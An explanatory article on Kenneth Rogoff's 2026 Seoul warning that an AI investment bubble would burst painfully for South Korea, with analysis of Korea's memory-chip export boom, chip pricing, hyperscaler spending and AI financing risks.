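# Kenneth Rogoff's warning that an AI bubble burst could hit South Korea hard

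## What did Rogoff say in Seoul?

On 12 November 2026 the American economist Kenneth Rogoff told a seminar at the Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, that the boom in artificial intelligence would end in a crash that would be very painful in Korea. Korean companies make many of the memory chips that go into AI data centres. The boom has raised their profits and therefore the government's tax revenue, but Rogoff advised the government not to raise its spending to match. He spoke while lawmakers were arguing over the 2027 budget, as EconoTimes' *Rogoff Warns South Korea's AI Boom Could Deepen Fiscal Strains* (2026) pointed out.

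Rogoff is the Maurits C. Boas Professor at Harvard University and a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble. Outside the profession he is best known for *This Time Is Different* (2009), a history of eight centuries of financial crises that he wrote with the economist Carmen Reinhart. UCLA, where he gave a named lecture in 2025-26, also credits him with pioneering work on exchange rates and the independence of central banks. The fullest account of the Seoul event is *AI 거품 꺼지면 한국 고통스러울 것…언제일진 몰라* by Kim Byeo-ri (2026), a reporter for the Herald Business daily. Kim writes that Rogoff made his name by warning of the 2008 financial crisis, the European debt crisis and the slump in Chinese property, though such lists tend to leave out warnings that proved wrong.

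### Some terms

AI is in a bubble if AI share prices and investment have risen higher than AI's future profits can justify. Nobody knows yet what those profits will be, so people can agree on every current figure and still disagree about whether a bubble exists.

In Seoul, Rogoff spoke of the bubble bursting, but his remarks do not separate two events that need not happen together. One is a share price fall among AI and chip companies, which would make Korean investors poorer and can happen while those companies are still selling more every quarter. The other is an AI spending cut, in which technology companies buy fewer data centres and fewer of the chips inside them. A few hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies that build and rent out computing capacity, do most of that buying, and a spending cut by them would take orders away from Korean factories.

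Two chip makers, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, dominate the KOSPI, South Korea's main stock index. By 20 July 2026, almost four months before the lecture, the index had fallen more than 25% from its June high, according to Wallstreetcn's *韩国“末日博士”：AI或许能改变世界，但阻止不了泡沫破裂* (2026).

Rogoff essentially advised Korea to preserve its fiscal space, which is how much more a government could borrow in a crisis without losing its lenders' confidence. No statistics office publishes this figure, because it depends on what lenders would do in a crisis that hasn't happened. Economists usually start from the debt ratio, which is government debt divided by annual gross domestic product (GDP). A low ratio generally suggests more fiscal space.

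### The lecture on debt

Most of the headlines came from a panel discussion that followed a lecture on government debt. The lecture's topic explains why Rogoff answered a question about AI by talking about budgets. The central bank's governor, Shin Hyun-song, proposed the lecture himself, according to Jeong Sang-gyun (2026) in *로고프 "부채 늘려 부양, 더 깊은 침체 불러..AI거품 꺼지면 한국은 큰 고통*, a report for the Financial News.

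Its title was "Debt supercycle versus secular stagnation", the names of two rival explanations for the weak growth and very low interest rates that followed 2008. Secular stagnation is the idea that ageing populations and slow productivity growth will keep growth and interest rates low in rich countries for a long time. In *Debt Supercycle versus Secular Stagnation*, a paper for a conference in Singapore, Rogoff (2024) wrote that few ideas of the past decade had influenced macroeconomic policy more, but he thinks it is greatly overblown. His slides for the same conference attribute much of the evidence for it to a debt supercycle, a wave of debt trouble that began in the United States, moved to Europe and has now perhaps reached China. He had already stated this view in the title of Rogoff (2016), *Debt Supercycle, Not Secular Stagnation*. A journal version of the Singapore paper followed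 in 2025, according to Rogoff's list of *Academic Papers*.

The dispute matters to finance ministries. If secular stagnation is the right explanation, interest rates will stay low and a government can carry a large debt cheaply for decades. If Rogoff is right, low rates were an after-effect of the crisis, and governments that relied on them when borrowing will have to refinance at higher rates.

Jeong reports that in Seoul Rogoff called the idea that debt is a "free lunch" a fundamental misjudgement, and the belief in permanently low interest rates a temporary illusion left by the 2008 financial crisis. He warned that growing public debt and rising real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) could together cause a major crisis. Governments that borrow to prop up consumption, without raising taxes or cutting other spending, may end up with a deeper slump than the one they wanted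 to avoid.

He also disputed the hope that AI will make economies grow fast enough to shrink their debts. He objected that in economic models, faster productivity growth also raises real interest rates. Jeong puts the US debt ratio at 126.8%. At that level, one extra percentage point of growth a year would by itself lower the ratio by roughly 1.3 points a year, since the same debt is measured against a larger economy, but one extra percentage point of interest on the whole debt would add roughly 1.3 points back. In practice the offset takes time, because a government pays the new rate only as it replaces maturing bonds, and interest rates need not rise by the full amount. Still, on this argument, higher interest costs would largely offset the benefit of faster growth, so a government could not count on growth to replace taxes and spending cuts.

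### What he said about AI and Korea

The panel followed. *로고프 "AI 열풍 붕괴 100% 확신, 한국도 타격"⋯확장재정에 경고* (Bae Geun-mi, 2026), an account in the business daily Etoday, includes the Bank of Korea's photograph of the event. It shows Rogoff with four others: Yoon Kyung-soo, head of the bank's economic research institute; Lee Jae-woo, a former deputy director of the IMF's research department; Lee Jae-won, a professor at Seoul National University; and Kim Jin-il, a member of the board that sets Korea's interest rates.

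Rogoff began by saying, "There is clearly going to be a bursting of the AI bubble," and went on to say that this "will be very painful in Korea". The English wording is that of the Korea Herald's reporter, Im (2026), in *Korea's AI windfall comes with risks*.

Rogoff did not know when the crash would come. According to Kim Byeo-ri, he added that prices might triple again first. This caveat makes the forecast of little use to an investor. A share that triples and then loses two thirds of its value is back where it started, so someone who sold on the day of the lecture could be right about the crash and still gain nothing. The caveat also means that no further rise in prices could count against his forecast. The delay also matters to a government, because each additional good year brings more revenue and more proposals for spending it.

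Rogoff still considered Korea's position enviable. He described the country as "almost like a suburb of Silicon Valley" and said that was much better than being outside it. He criticized what a government does with the proceeds from chips and AI, but the reports don't show him advising Korea to make fewer chips or rely less on AI.

Rogoff said Korea has to be clear about how fast it can spend the money coming in. A country cannot keep raising its spending every time conditions improve, he said, because the swings will be very large. Some countries that collected a lot of tax from high profits and rising prices may turn out to be unprepared. According to Kim Byeo-ri, he cited several studies, without naming them, showing that countries with relatively low public debt cope better when such a shock arrives. In Bae's account of the same advice, a crisis does much more damage if a government keeps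 raising the level of spending it treats as normal.

For example, suppose a government's revenue rises from 100 to 120 for three years and then returns to 100. If it has spent the extra 20 a year on higher pensions and public salaries, it faces a gap of 20 in every year after the boom. It must then borrow, raise taxes or cut pensions and salaries that people now regard as theirs. If it has saved the money or repaid debt, it enters the downturn 60 better off and with no new commitments. Rogoff saw the political difficulty. According to Im's report, he told the Koreans, "You are starting from a very favorable position," and said that this in itself would make the demands on the budget very big.

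He expected the largest of those demands to come from a conflict between generations. Older people hold much of the wealth and housing, and AI threatens their livelihoods less than those of the young. The government would have to use its budgets to strike a bargain between the elderly, who worked hard to build a great country, and the young, who need hope. Jeong reports that he also expected Korea's rapid ageing to push the debt ratio up further. Korea's spending is therefore set to grow regardless of the windfall, which makes his advice harder to follow than it would be in a younger country.

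### The reply to Musk, and other remarks

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, is among those who argue that AI will produce such abundance that nobody needs to worry about inflation. Rogoff called Musk a great visionary and a genius who, to put it generously, had not properly studied inflation and macroeconomics. He said that real estate will not become abundant and that AI will make minerals more expensive by using so many of them. Bae adds that people's wants develop along with technology, and an economy always produces new things for them to buy.

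Land and minerals can become more expensive without causing inflation, which is a rise in average prices. If a household spends 30% of its budget on housing and the rest on things that AI makes 10% cheaper, a 10% rise in housing costs still leaves its total bill 4% lower. With a 30% rise in housing costs, the bill goes up by 2%. The outcome depends on how much of people's spending goes to things AI cannot multiply. The point about new wants supports Rogoff here, since people who save money on cheap goods may spend it bidding for the same apartments in Seoul. Central banks also influence average prices, but the reported exchange did not cover their role.

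He praised the Bank of Korea's efforts to widen the international use of the won. He said the won would not become a global currency, but wider use would save costs and give the country some protection, and modern technology has made this far cheaper to do. The Asia Business Daily's *Rogoff* (2026) reported that in January he had told Korean journalists in Philadelphia that the won was significantly undervalued and would probably rise within two to three years. He offered more sympathy than advice on the rivalry between the United States and China, asking his listeners how they would behave if their parents were fighting. He said Korea has to balance between two camps with different AI standards as well as between currencies.

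The other panellists broadly shared his caution about public money. In Bae's summary, they were concerned about AI-driven credit expansion and the pressure of ageing on public debt, and they advised protecting fiscal space and the central bank's independence. Lee Jae-woo pointed to the enormous sums that hyperscalers have been borrowing. This adds to Rogoff's warning, because companies that build data centres on credit are less able to get through a disappointing year than those that use their own profits, since their lenders may stop lending.

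### Where the press accounts differ

The public record of these remarks consists of newspaper reports, most published within a few hours of the event. Im quoted Rogoff in English, while the Korean-language reporters translated him, so some differences in tone may come from translation.

The reports differ most on how certain he was. In Bae's version, he says he can predict an enormous collapse with "100%" certainty. Im's version has "clearly", and Kim Byeo-ri's uses a Korean word close to it. These may well be different sentences, since Bae notes that he repeated the warning several times. Edaily's *로고프 "AI 거품 언젠가 터진다…한국, 재정 여력 지켜야"* (2026), published at 14:31 that afternoon, has "will burst" in its headline, while the summary of Seoul Shinmun's *AI 거품 언젠가 꺼져… 호황 믿고 재정지출 늘리면 안 돼* (2026) says only that the bubble "could" deflate some day. On balance, the evidence suggests that he had no doubt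 the bubble would burst and freely admitted that he could not say when.

The claim that Korea would be hit harder than other countries has weaker support. Im wrote that a burst could hit South Korea "particularly hard", but Rogoff's quoted words are "very painful in Korea", which don't compare Korea with anywhere else. Jeong comes closer to a comparison, reporting that Rogoff called Korea the greatest beneficiary of the demand for AI chips and said it "could" suffer greatly. It is reasonable to infer that whoever gains most from a boom has the most to lose, but Rogoff offered no figures to show this, such as estimates of lost output, exports, jobs or tax revenue.

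Kim Byeo-ri reports that Rogoff also qualified his remarks about the generations, saying that he did not know Korea's figures and was describing how things generally stand between old and young. Im omits this qualification and presents the unequal split of wealth and housing as a challenge for Korea in particular. EconoTimes, working from the Korea Herald's story, turned the remark into a statement about "older Koreans".

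The evening version of the Financial News report, Jeong (2026), *부채 늘려 경기 부양, 영원한 저금리 환상 속에서나 가능*, closes by attacking the government's spending plan for 2026 to 2030 as a bet on optimistic tax forecasts. This is some of the sharpest criticism of the Korean government in the coverage, but it is the newspaper's judgement, not Rogoff's, and uses figures from the plan. Rogoff reportedly gave more general advice, that Korea should weigh the costs and benefits of each use of the chip money.

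## How did Korea's economy come to depend on AI spending?

Rogoff gave no figures for Korea's dependence on AI, but the trade ministry publishes export figures every month. In November 2026, Korea exported goods worth $121.64 billion, 100.2% more than a year earlier, and chips made up 51.8% of the total, according to *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다* (Park Ji-eun, 2026) on the news site iNews24. Chip exports rose 264.9% to $62.98 billion. These growth rates imply that chips were only about 28% of exports in November 2025 and account for three quarters of the increase since then.

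Computer exports more than quintupled over the same year. Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026) attributes this to demand for the drives that store data in AI data centres. Excluding chips and computers, Korean exports still rose by a little over 22%, so the rest of Korean industry isn't shrinking.

Korea's dependence on AI spending is recent. During the chip slump of 2023, the Bank of Korea thought a recovery would hinge on Chinese smartphone buyers as well as American data centres (Asia Business Daily, *Korean Semiconductor Depends on Recovery of Chinese Smartphone Consumption*). In 2024, chipmaking was 10.1% of Korea's manufacturing output (The Korea Times, *Chipmaking accounts for over 10% of Korea's manufacturing output in 2024*, 2026). In November 2026, a Bank of Korea official told reporters that IT manufacturing, which includes chips, had gone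 from 9% of GDP to more than 20% in a single year (Hong Ji-hee, *한은 성장률 '확' 높인 이유⋯"IT 제조업 비중 2배 이상 ↑*, 2026). Most of that increase came from higher prices for what existing factories make, since no country can build enough factories in a year to account for it.

### From a data centre budget to Korean memory

A hyperscaler building an AI data centre spends part of its budget on land, buildings and power, and much of the rest on servers. The most expensive part of an AI server is usually the graphics processing unit (GPU), a processor that does huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs most of these GPUs, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them. A GPU also needs memory chips to hold the data it works on.

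DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is a computer's ordinary working memory. It stores each bit as an electric charge in a microscopic capacitor. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second and loses its data when the power goes off. Flash memory, also called NAND, traps the charge behind an insulator and holds it for years without power. It is slower and cheaper than DRAM, and data centres use it in solid-state drives for training data and saved copies of models. To make HBM (high-bandwidth memory), manufacturers stack eight or twelve DRAM chips, run vertical connections through them and place the stack right beside the processor, where about two thousand wires can carry data at the same time.

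AI needs so much memory because a language model contains billions of numbers, called parameters, and the processor has to read through them again for every word the model produces. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupies 100 gigabytes. To write 50 words a second for one user, the processor would have to read 5,000 gigabytes every second, roughly a hundred times what one ordinary DRAM module can deliver. Engineers reduce the load by serving many users with each reading and by designing models that use only some of their parameters for any one word. But companies have tended to use these savings for larger models and longer conversations, and the server also has to hold the contents of every open conversation in memory.

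Samsung Electronics and SK hynix are the leading makers of memory chips and, with the American company Micron, make most of the world's DRAM. They sell HBM mainly to the designers of AI processors, and server DRAM and drives to server makers and hyperscalers. A stack of HBM often goes from Korea to Taiwan, where TSMC mounts it next to a processor, and then to an assembly plant in another country before it reaches an American data centre. Export figures by destination are therefore a poor guide to who ultimately pays. The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026) puts November's exports to China at $30.62 billion and those to the United States at $26.22 billion, but a chip shipped to China or Southeast Asia may well be for a server that an American hyperscaler ordered.

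### Profits first, wages later

Samsung earned an operating profit of 107.4 trillion won (about $80 billion) in July to September 2026, almost nine times as much as a year earlier. Its chip division earned 106.5 trillion of that, according to Park's *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조* (2026). The division that makes the phones, televisions and appliances most people know Samsung for lost 0.8 trillion. Nam's *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026) reports that SK hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on sales of 104.6 trillion, an operating margin of 80%, which almost no manufacturer ever achieves. In July the two companies made up more than half the value of the KOSPI, according to the Chinese business outlet Caixin.

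Shin, the Bank of Korea's governor, expects Korean chip companies to earn nearly 700 trillion won in operating profit in 2026, equivalent to more than a fifth of national income. He expects the money to reach other Koreans through corporate taxes, dividends and investment (Lee Hyo-jin, 2026, *BOK sharply upgrades 2027 growth forecast to 4.1% from 2.9%*).

Little of the chip boom has reached households so far. Private consumption fell 0.2% in the third quarter, the first quarterly fall in nearly four years, even though GDP grew 1.0%. Chipmaking creates few jobs for its size, and the Bank of Korea's research chief said in Hong's report that employment may not rise much even once the boom spreads. The bank expects the boom to start spreading in earnest in the first quarter of 2027, through investment, staff bonuses and public spending, according to Edaily's *한은 "반도체 호황 파급효과 내년 1분기부터 뚜렷해질 것"*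 (2026).

How much the crash Rogoff warns of would hurt households depends partly on when it comes. In late 2026 the boom is mostly raising company profits and tax receipts, which can fall a long way before ordinary families have to change their plans. If the bank's forecast is right, a crash in 2028 would also hit people who had got used to larger bonuses.

### Why memory prices swing

One company's standard DRAM chip can usually replace another's, so buyers shop on price. Makers cannot quickly produce more when demand jumps, because a new plant takes years to build and equip. In the meantime, a hyperscaler with an expensive data centre half finished will pay very high prices for the memory chips it still needs.

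A small shortage can therefore raise the price a lot. If buyers cut their purchases by only 2% when the price rises by 10%, the price has to rise by about 25% to remove a 5% shortfall. A 5% surplus would lower it by a similar amount. According to Park's *SK하이닉스 곽노정 "최대 실적보다 중요한 건 사업 구조 변화* (2026), makers responded to strong demand in past cycles by expanding production, which led to a glut and a collapse in prices.

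HBM has made this shortage worse. It competes with ordinary DRAM for production capacity, so making more HBM leaves less capacity for ordinary memory. On SK hynix's October earnings call, management argued that more investment and more plants no longer increase supply proportionally, because HBM takes more resources to make and finer manufacturing now yields smaller gains in bits per chip (Dong Jing, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). The company expects demand to exceed supply until 2030.

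SK hynix also said that customers want more than twice what it can supply. That figure may overstate demand, because buyers who expect to receive half of what they request have a reason to request double, and they can withdraw the excess when the shortage eases. The Bank of Korea has been more careful about dates than SK hynix. According to *성장률 3.3%로 끌어올린 반도체…한은 "내년 상반기까지 호황* (Im Woo-seop and Lee Do-hoon, 2026), the bank assumed in August only that the shortage would last at least until the first half of 2027. It said the outcome after that would depend on how long AI demand lasts and how fast the chip makers expand.

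The memory chip shortage has spread well beyond AI. Samsung reported higher memory prices for every type of use in the third quarter, led by servers. Hyperscalers have bid up the price of DRAM even for a phone maker in India. Korea is therefore more exposed to AI spending than the share of its chips that go into AI servers suggests, because a cut in that spending would also lower the price of the chips it sells for phones and laptops.

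DRAM prices have recently been rising more slowly. The contract price of a standard DDR5 DRAM chip rose from $45 in July to $51 in November, according to Park's report on the trade figures, and the price of a standard flash chip fell about 8% in November alone. If DRAM stayed at $51 for another year, its price would add nothing to export growth in November 2027. Exports would then appear to stall after growing 264.9% in 2026, and some people would probably call it a crash, although Korea would be earning just as much as before.

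### Price and volume

Suppose Korea exports 100 tonnes of chips at $10 million a tonne and earns $1,000 million. The next year it exports 105 tonnes at $19 million a tonne and earns $1,995 million. The value of its exports nearly doubles, although the volume rises only 5%. If a tonne costs $6 million to make in both years, profit more than triples, from $400 million to $1,365 million.

Something similar has happened in Korea. In May the Bank of Korea assumed that the volume of chip exports would grow by about 16% in 2026, according to the Asia Business Daily's *If Semiconductor Export Volume Rises Over 20%, Growth Above 3% Possible*. If November's volume was up by that much, the average price must have more than tripled for the value to rise 264.9%. This is a rough estimate, since the assumption is months old and covers the whole year. Part of the increase in the average price also reflects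 a shift towards more expensive products such as HBM. But even if volume had grown by 50%, the average price would still have more than doubled.

Korea's growth figures look modest next to its exports because real GDP measures how much an economy produces after removing changes in price. The four quarterly growth rates in Xinhua's *S. Korea's real GDP grows 1.0 pct on quarter in Q3* (2026) compound to real GDP growth of about 3.3% over the year to the third quarter. Real gross domestic income, which measures what the country's output can buy, rose 18.8%, the fastest growth since 1977. Income grew faster than output because each chip Korea sold paid for far more imported oil and machinery than a year before.

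That income could vanish the same way. If chip prices halved, profits and tax payments could fall sharply even if Korean factories ran at full speed and real GDP barely changed at first. Export prices and company profits are therefore worth watching, along with GDP, for signs of a burst.

Chips contribute a lot to South Korea's real growth. The Bank of Korea expects the economy to grow by 3.9% in 2026 and 4.1% in 2027. In August, it raised its 2026 forecast by 0.7 percentage points and attributed 0.35 points of that increase to chips. To calculate an industry's total contribution to growth, the bank multiplies the industry's real growth by its share of the economy in the previous year. IT manufacturing was 9% of GDP in 2025. If its output grew by 16% in 2026, in line with the bank's assumption for chip exports, it would add about 1.4 points to growth, more than a third of the total. This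 rough estimate leaves out chip makers' spending on new plants and machines, so the full effect is probably larger.

The same method explains why chips could add more to GDP growth in 2027 even if their exports grow more slowly. In May the bank expected growth in chip export volume to slow to about 10% that year. But the industry's share of GDP has passed 20%, so 10% growth would now add 2 points to GDP growth, more than 16% growth added at the old share. Higher prices in 2026 thus raise measured growth in 2027. The bank's research chief denied that this is a statistical illusion, telling reporters that the old weights would understate GDP. He has a point, because chips are now a larger part of what Korea earns. But the larger weight also makes a downturn worse. A 10% fall in IT output would have cut growth by 0.9 points at the old share and would cut it by 2 points at the new one.

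Forecasts have changed quickly in this boom. Lee Do-hoon (2026) pointed out in *한은, 내년 성장률 4.1%로 '껑충'⋯낙관 시나리오도 뛰어넘게 한 '반도체'* that the Bank of Korea's new growth forecast for 2027, 4.1%, is higher than the 3.5% in the optimistic scenario it published in August. Forecasters who underestimated the boom by that much may also fail to predict a downturn.

### How far do long-term contracts protect the sellers?

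SK hynix argues that its business has changed. It has signed long-term supply agreements with 14 large customers, including the main cloud companies, covering more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. Dong says the agreements usually run for five years, keep the price within a set range and require deposits. The company also says its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out until 2029, though that includes amounts still under negotiation. In a report for the trade publication Digitimes, *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, Hsiao (2026) suggests that the familiar boom and bust is giving way to something steadier "for now".

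In the third quarter, SK hynix had sales of 104.6 trillion won and costs of about 21.3 trillion. If the market price of memory halved while volume and costs stayed the same, operating profit without such contracts would fall by 63%, to 31 trillion won. If contracts covered half the sales and kept the price on that half from dropping more than 20%, the average price would fall by 35% and profit by 44%, to about 47 trillion. The 20% limit is invented, and the real protection depends on how low the agreed price range goes, but the example gives a fair idea of the scale.

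The contracts would help less if the customers were in trouble. A hyperscaler that no longer wants the chips can ask for new terms, or give up its deposit if that costs less than taking delivery. SK hynix could sue to enforce the contract, but it hopes to keep selling chips to that company for decades. Many of the 14 customers are also betting on the same AI revenue. If two of them cut their budgets in the same quarter, a contract with one gives little insurance against trouble at the other.

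The agreements probably do more to prevent a glut. A maker that knows what its customers plan to buy in 2028 can build for that amount instead of guessing, and overbuilding on guesses caused much of the trouble in the past. This only works if competitors also limit what they build.

### New plants and CXMT

All the large memory chip makers have reasons to expand. SK hynix plans to bring its new M15X plant to full capacity by the end of 2026, open the first of its Yongin plants in 2027, and raise investment substantially that year. Its finance chief expects cloud companies to increase their capital spending by more than 60% in 2027, though his company would benefit from that spending. In the United States, Micron is building DRAM plants in Idaho and New York, and SK hynix is building an HBM packaging plant in Indiana. Samsung predicts that AI demand will exceed supply by even more in 2027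 than in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). If so, the companies will find buyers for the new output at first, but they risk oversupply once all the plants ordered at the height of the shortage are running.

Chinese makers are harder to predict. The largest Chinese DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), was raising money by issuing new shares in July 2026, according to a Caixin headline. Hong (2026), in *한은 "반도체 복합 충격 와도 내년 3%대 성장·수출 1조달러*, explained that a Bank of Korea report on 26 November listed the arrival of such newcomers among the main differences between this boom and earlier ones. In the past, the leading makers raised production when newcomers threatened to enter, which limited the rise in prices and made entry less attractive. This time prices kept rising even as supply grew, and Chinese makers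 are entering.

CXMT could hurt Korean chipmakers without matching their HBM. The Korean makers have shifted capacity towards HBM, leaving a shortage of ordinary DRAM that a newcomer can fill with simpler chips. If buyers respond to price as weakly as in the example above, an extra 5% of supply would cut the price of ordinary DRAM by about a quarter. China is also Korea's largest export market, so CXMT would probably win some of its first customers from the Korean makers.

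Rhee Chang-yong, Shin's predecessor as governor, said at a conference in September that Korea's gains come from the competitiveness of its two companies, but also partly from the conflict between the United States and China, and he called that part a windfall. *Korea still riding AI investment supercycle, but risks are building* (Lee Yeon-woo, 2026) reports that Rhee warned that high prices are also bringing in cash for second-tier chip makers, including Chinese ones. If they invest it during a downturn, while the leaders are cutting back, they could catch up quickly.

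If chips became cheap, Korea's windfall could shrink even while hyperscalers kept raising their budgets every year. This danger is different from the one Rogoff described in Seoul, but the two would have much the same effect on the Korean budget.

### Korea and Taiwan

Taiwan is the obvious country to compare with Korea, since both sell AI data centre hardware to the same few buyers. Taiwan's companies manufacture AI processors and assemble servers, while Korea's mostly supply memory. In December 2025 Taiwan's central bank expected growth of more than 7% for that year, the highest since 2011, and attributed much of it to AI demand for the island's chips and servers (*近期 AI 發展趨勢對台灣經濟成長影響與 Dot-com泡沫成因之比較*, 2025).

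Korea's boom came later than Taiwan's and has produced slower real growth, even though Korean chip makers earn very large profits. This is probably because Taiwan gained more from higher volume, which real GDP measures, and Korea more from higher prices. In a crash, Korea's memory makers would lose orders and have to sell their remaining chips at lower prices. Taiwan's TSMC makes processors to each customer's own design, so its prices tend to hold up better when orders fall because customers cannot simply switch to a cheaper supplier.

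Korea, on the other hand, has more industries to rely on if chip sales fall. It exported $58.7 billion of goods other than chips in November, including cars, ships, fuels and petrochemicals. Taiwan has no car or shipbuilding industry on that scale, and its factories depend on AI at more stages of production. Taiwan may well be the more concentrated of the two economies, with Korea exposed to the more volatile product.

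For years, Korea has wanted to make more kinds of chips. AMRO, an organisation that monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia, warned in *Tariffs, Tech Controls, and Techno-nationalism* (2026) that exports dominated by memory chips leave Korea very sensitive to global technology cycles. It found that a shortage of chip designers, weak links between companies and universities, and underdeveloped smaller suppliers hold back Korea's move into logic chips, which process data.

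The chip boom may itself make it harder for Korea's other industries to grow. Kim Hyun-tae of the Korea Institute of Finance argues that chips draw money and workers away from other industries, while the foreign currency they earn strengthens the won and hurts other exporters (Im Woo-seop, *내년 3.1% 성장 반도체 의존 심화⋯다른 산업 키워야*, 2026). Economists call this Dutch disease, after the harm natural gas exports did to Dutch manufacturers in the 1960s and 1970s. The evidence for it in Korea is mixed so far. Most other large export categories grew in November, but car exports, which gain little from AI, fell by 2.8%. The Korea Times attributes that fall to fewer used-vehicle shipments rather than a strong won.

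## Is the AI boom a bubble, and must it burst?

Korea's chip profits will last only while hyperscalers keep buying, and hyperscalers can't keep buying unless AI eventually earns enough to cover their spending. If it never does, the boom is a bubble, however useful the technology is. *Manias, panics and AI*, a column in Arab News, distinguishes booms that built something useful, such as Britain's railways, from those that didn't, such as the Dutch tulip mania. The railways still ruined many of their investors, so investors in AI could also lose their money even if it works.

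### What AI would have to earn

Google expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years. A company that spends $100 million on such equipment and wants a return of 10% a year has to earn about $23 million a year from it, after electricity and other running costs. If better chips make the equipment worthless after four years, the company has to earn about $31.5 million a year. Nobody will know how long the equipment will stay useful until it is old, which is one reason it is hard to recognise a bubble early.

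Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest a combined $720-740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* by the technology blogger Charles Fitzgerald (2026). About 65% of Google's spending on computing infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking, and the rest on data centres. If all four companies divide their investment that way, and their buildings last 20 years, the 2026 investment alone has to bring in roughly $140 billion a year after running costs. The total overstates AI investment, since some of Amazon's money goes on warehouses.

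Cloud revenue at Amazon, Microsoft and Google grew by 39%, 48% and 103% in the year to the third quarter, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026). The three businesses together took in about $110 billion in three months, some $39 billion more than a year earlier, or $157 billion more at an annual rate. Electricity and staff costs use up part of the increase, and part of Google's growth came from selling its own AI processors to other companies. The extra revenue probably doesn't yet cover what the 2026 investment requires, but it isn't hopelessly short. Meta earns its return separately, through better advertising.

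But the amount AI must earn keeps rising as companies invest more. Investment by the four companies rose 84% over the same year, while the revenue of the three cloud businesses rose about 56%. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably invest a trillion dollars in 2027, which on the same assumptions would add another $190 billion a year to what AI must earn.

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) used a model of the economy to estimate how large a productivity boom would be consistent with the investment projected through 2027. They found that AI would have to add between 5 and 58 percentage points to GDP growth in total by 2030, a range that includes both a good decade and the largest economic change in history.

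The IMF expects less than either. In *The specter of AI-led slowdown*, the economist Dambisa Moyo (2026) cites its estimate that AI could add up to half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade, or about 2 points by 2030. The comparison is loose, because the IMF's figure covers the whole world, while the Wachters start from the spending of five American companies. Still, the gap suggests that either those companies are investing too much or the IMF is badly underestimating AI.

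### Cash and debt

Free cash flow is the money a company's operations bring in minus what it invests. In the third quarter, Meta's operations brought in about $32.8 billion and it invested $34.9 billion, leaving it $2.1 billion short. Alphabet, Google's parent, was $9.1 billion short and Amazon $33.5 billion, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over. Over twelve months, the four companies had a combined free cash flow of $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier. S&P Global Ratings expects six hyperscalers (these four, Oracle and SpaceX) to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

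A shortfall is normal for a company that builds ahead of its revenue, and some of Alphabet's came from a $5.2 billion European Union fine. But investors have started to mind. Jun (2026) reported in *KOSPI falls 3.48% as US tech earnings fuel AI investment concerns* that Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% in a day after weak results and a wider cash deficit, even though its cloud revenue had doubled. Hyperscalers that borrow also need their lenders to stay confident. EconoFact, which publishes economists' briefings on policy questions, gives the example of the American railways, which borrowed heavily to build new lines until there were more railway bonds for sale than investors wanted. Many railways then went bankrupt, causing one of New York's biggest banks to fail, and the panic of 1873 followed.

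Some of the new lending comes from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies and disclose much less than banks do. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, found that these funds had over $200 billion in outstanding loans to AI-related companies, up from almost nothing. They projected that the total would reach $300-600 billion by 2030. They also found that AI companies pay almost the same interest margin as other borrowers, 6.2 percentage points against 6.1. Lenders apparently consider AI companies about as risky as other borrowers, while shareholders pay prices that assume extraordinary profits, so at least one of the two groups is probably wrong.

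Other deals make it hard to tell who would bear the losses. In circular financing, a chip maker or hyperscaler buys a stake in an AI company, which then commits to buying chips or computing power from its new shareholder. The investment comes back as revenue, so the shareholder's sales look stronger than outside demand justifies. According to the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026), developers also build data centres and lease them to hyperscalers on long contracts with exit clauses. A hyperscaler that uses its exit clause can leave the developer with an empty building and a loan to repay.

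Interest rates have made all this more expensive. In late October, Moyo wrote that yields on 10-year and 30-year US Treasury bonds were approaching levels last seen in 2002. Other borrowers pay a margin on top of Treasury yields. Meta had issued debt at 7.5%, and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank had sold seven-year bonds at 9.75%.

Higher interest rates hurt share prices more than they hurt the profitability of servers. If the company with $100 million of equipment needs a return of 12% instead of 10%, the equipment has to earn about $24.3 million a year instead of $23 million. Strong demand could easily cover the difference. But a profit expected in ten years is worth about a sixth less today at 12% than at 10%, and much of the value of AI shares comes from profits that far off. A rise in Treasury yields could therefore make AI shares fall long before it made a data centre unprofitable.

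However, hyperscalers have so far paid for most of their data centres with their own cash, according to *AI 거품 붕괴, 닷컴 몰락보다 더 치명적일 수도* (2026), Song Kyung-jae's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. In the same article, Jeremy Stein, a Harvard economist and former governor of the US Federal Reserve, says he doesn't expect a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis. But he expects an AI bust to do more economic damage than the dot-com crash, and admits that nobody understands all the links between the companies.

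### OpenAI's missed target

In early December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was falling behind its revenue plan. Its annualized revenue at the end of November was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal forecast (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*). Korean shares fell 5% on the news (Yonhap, 2026, *Seoul shares tumble 5% to end 6-day winning streak*).

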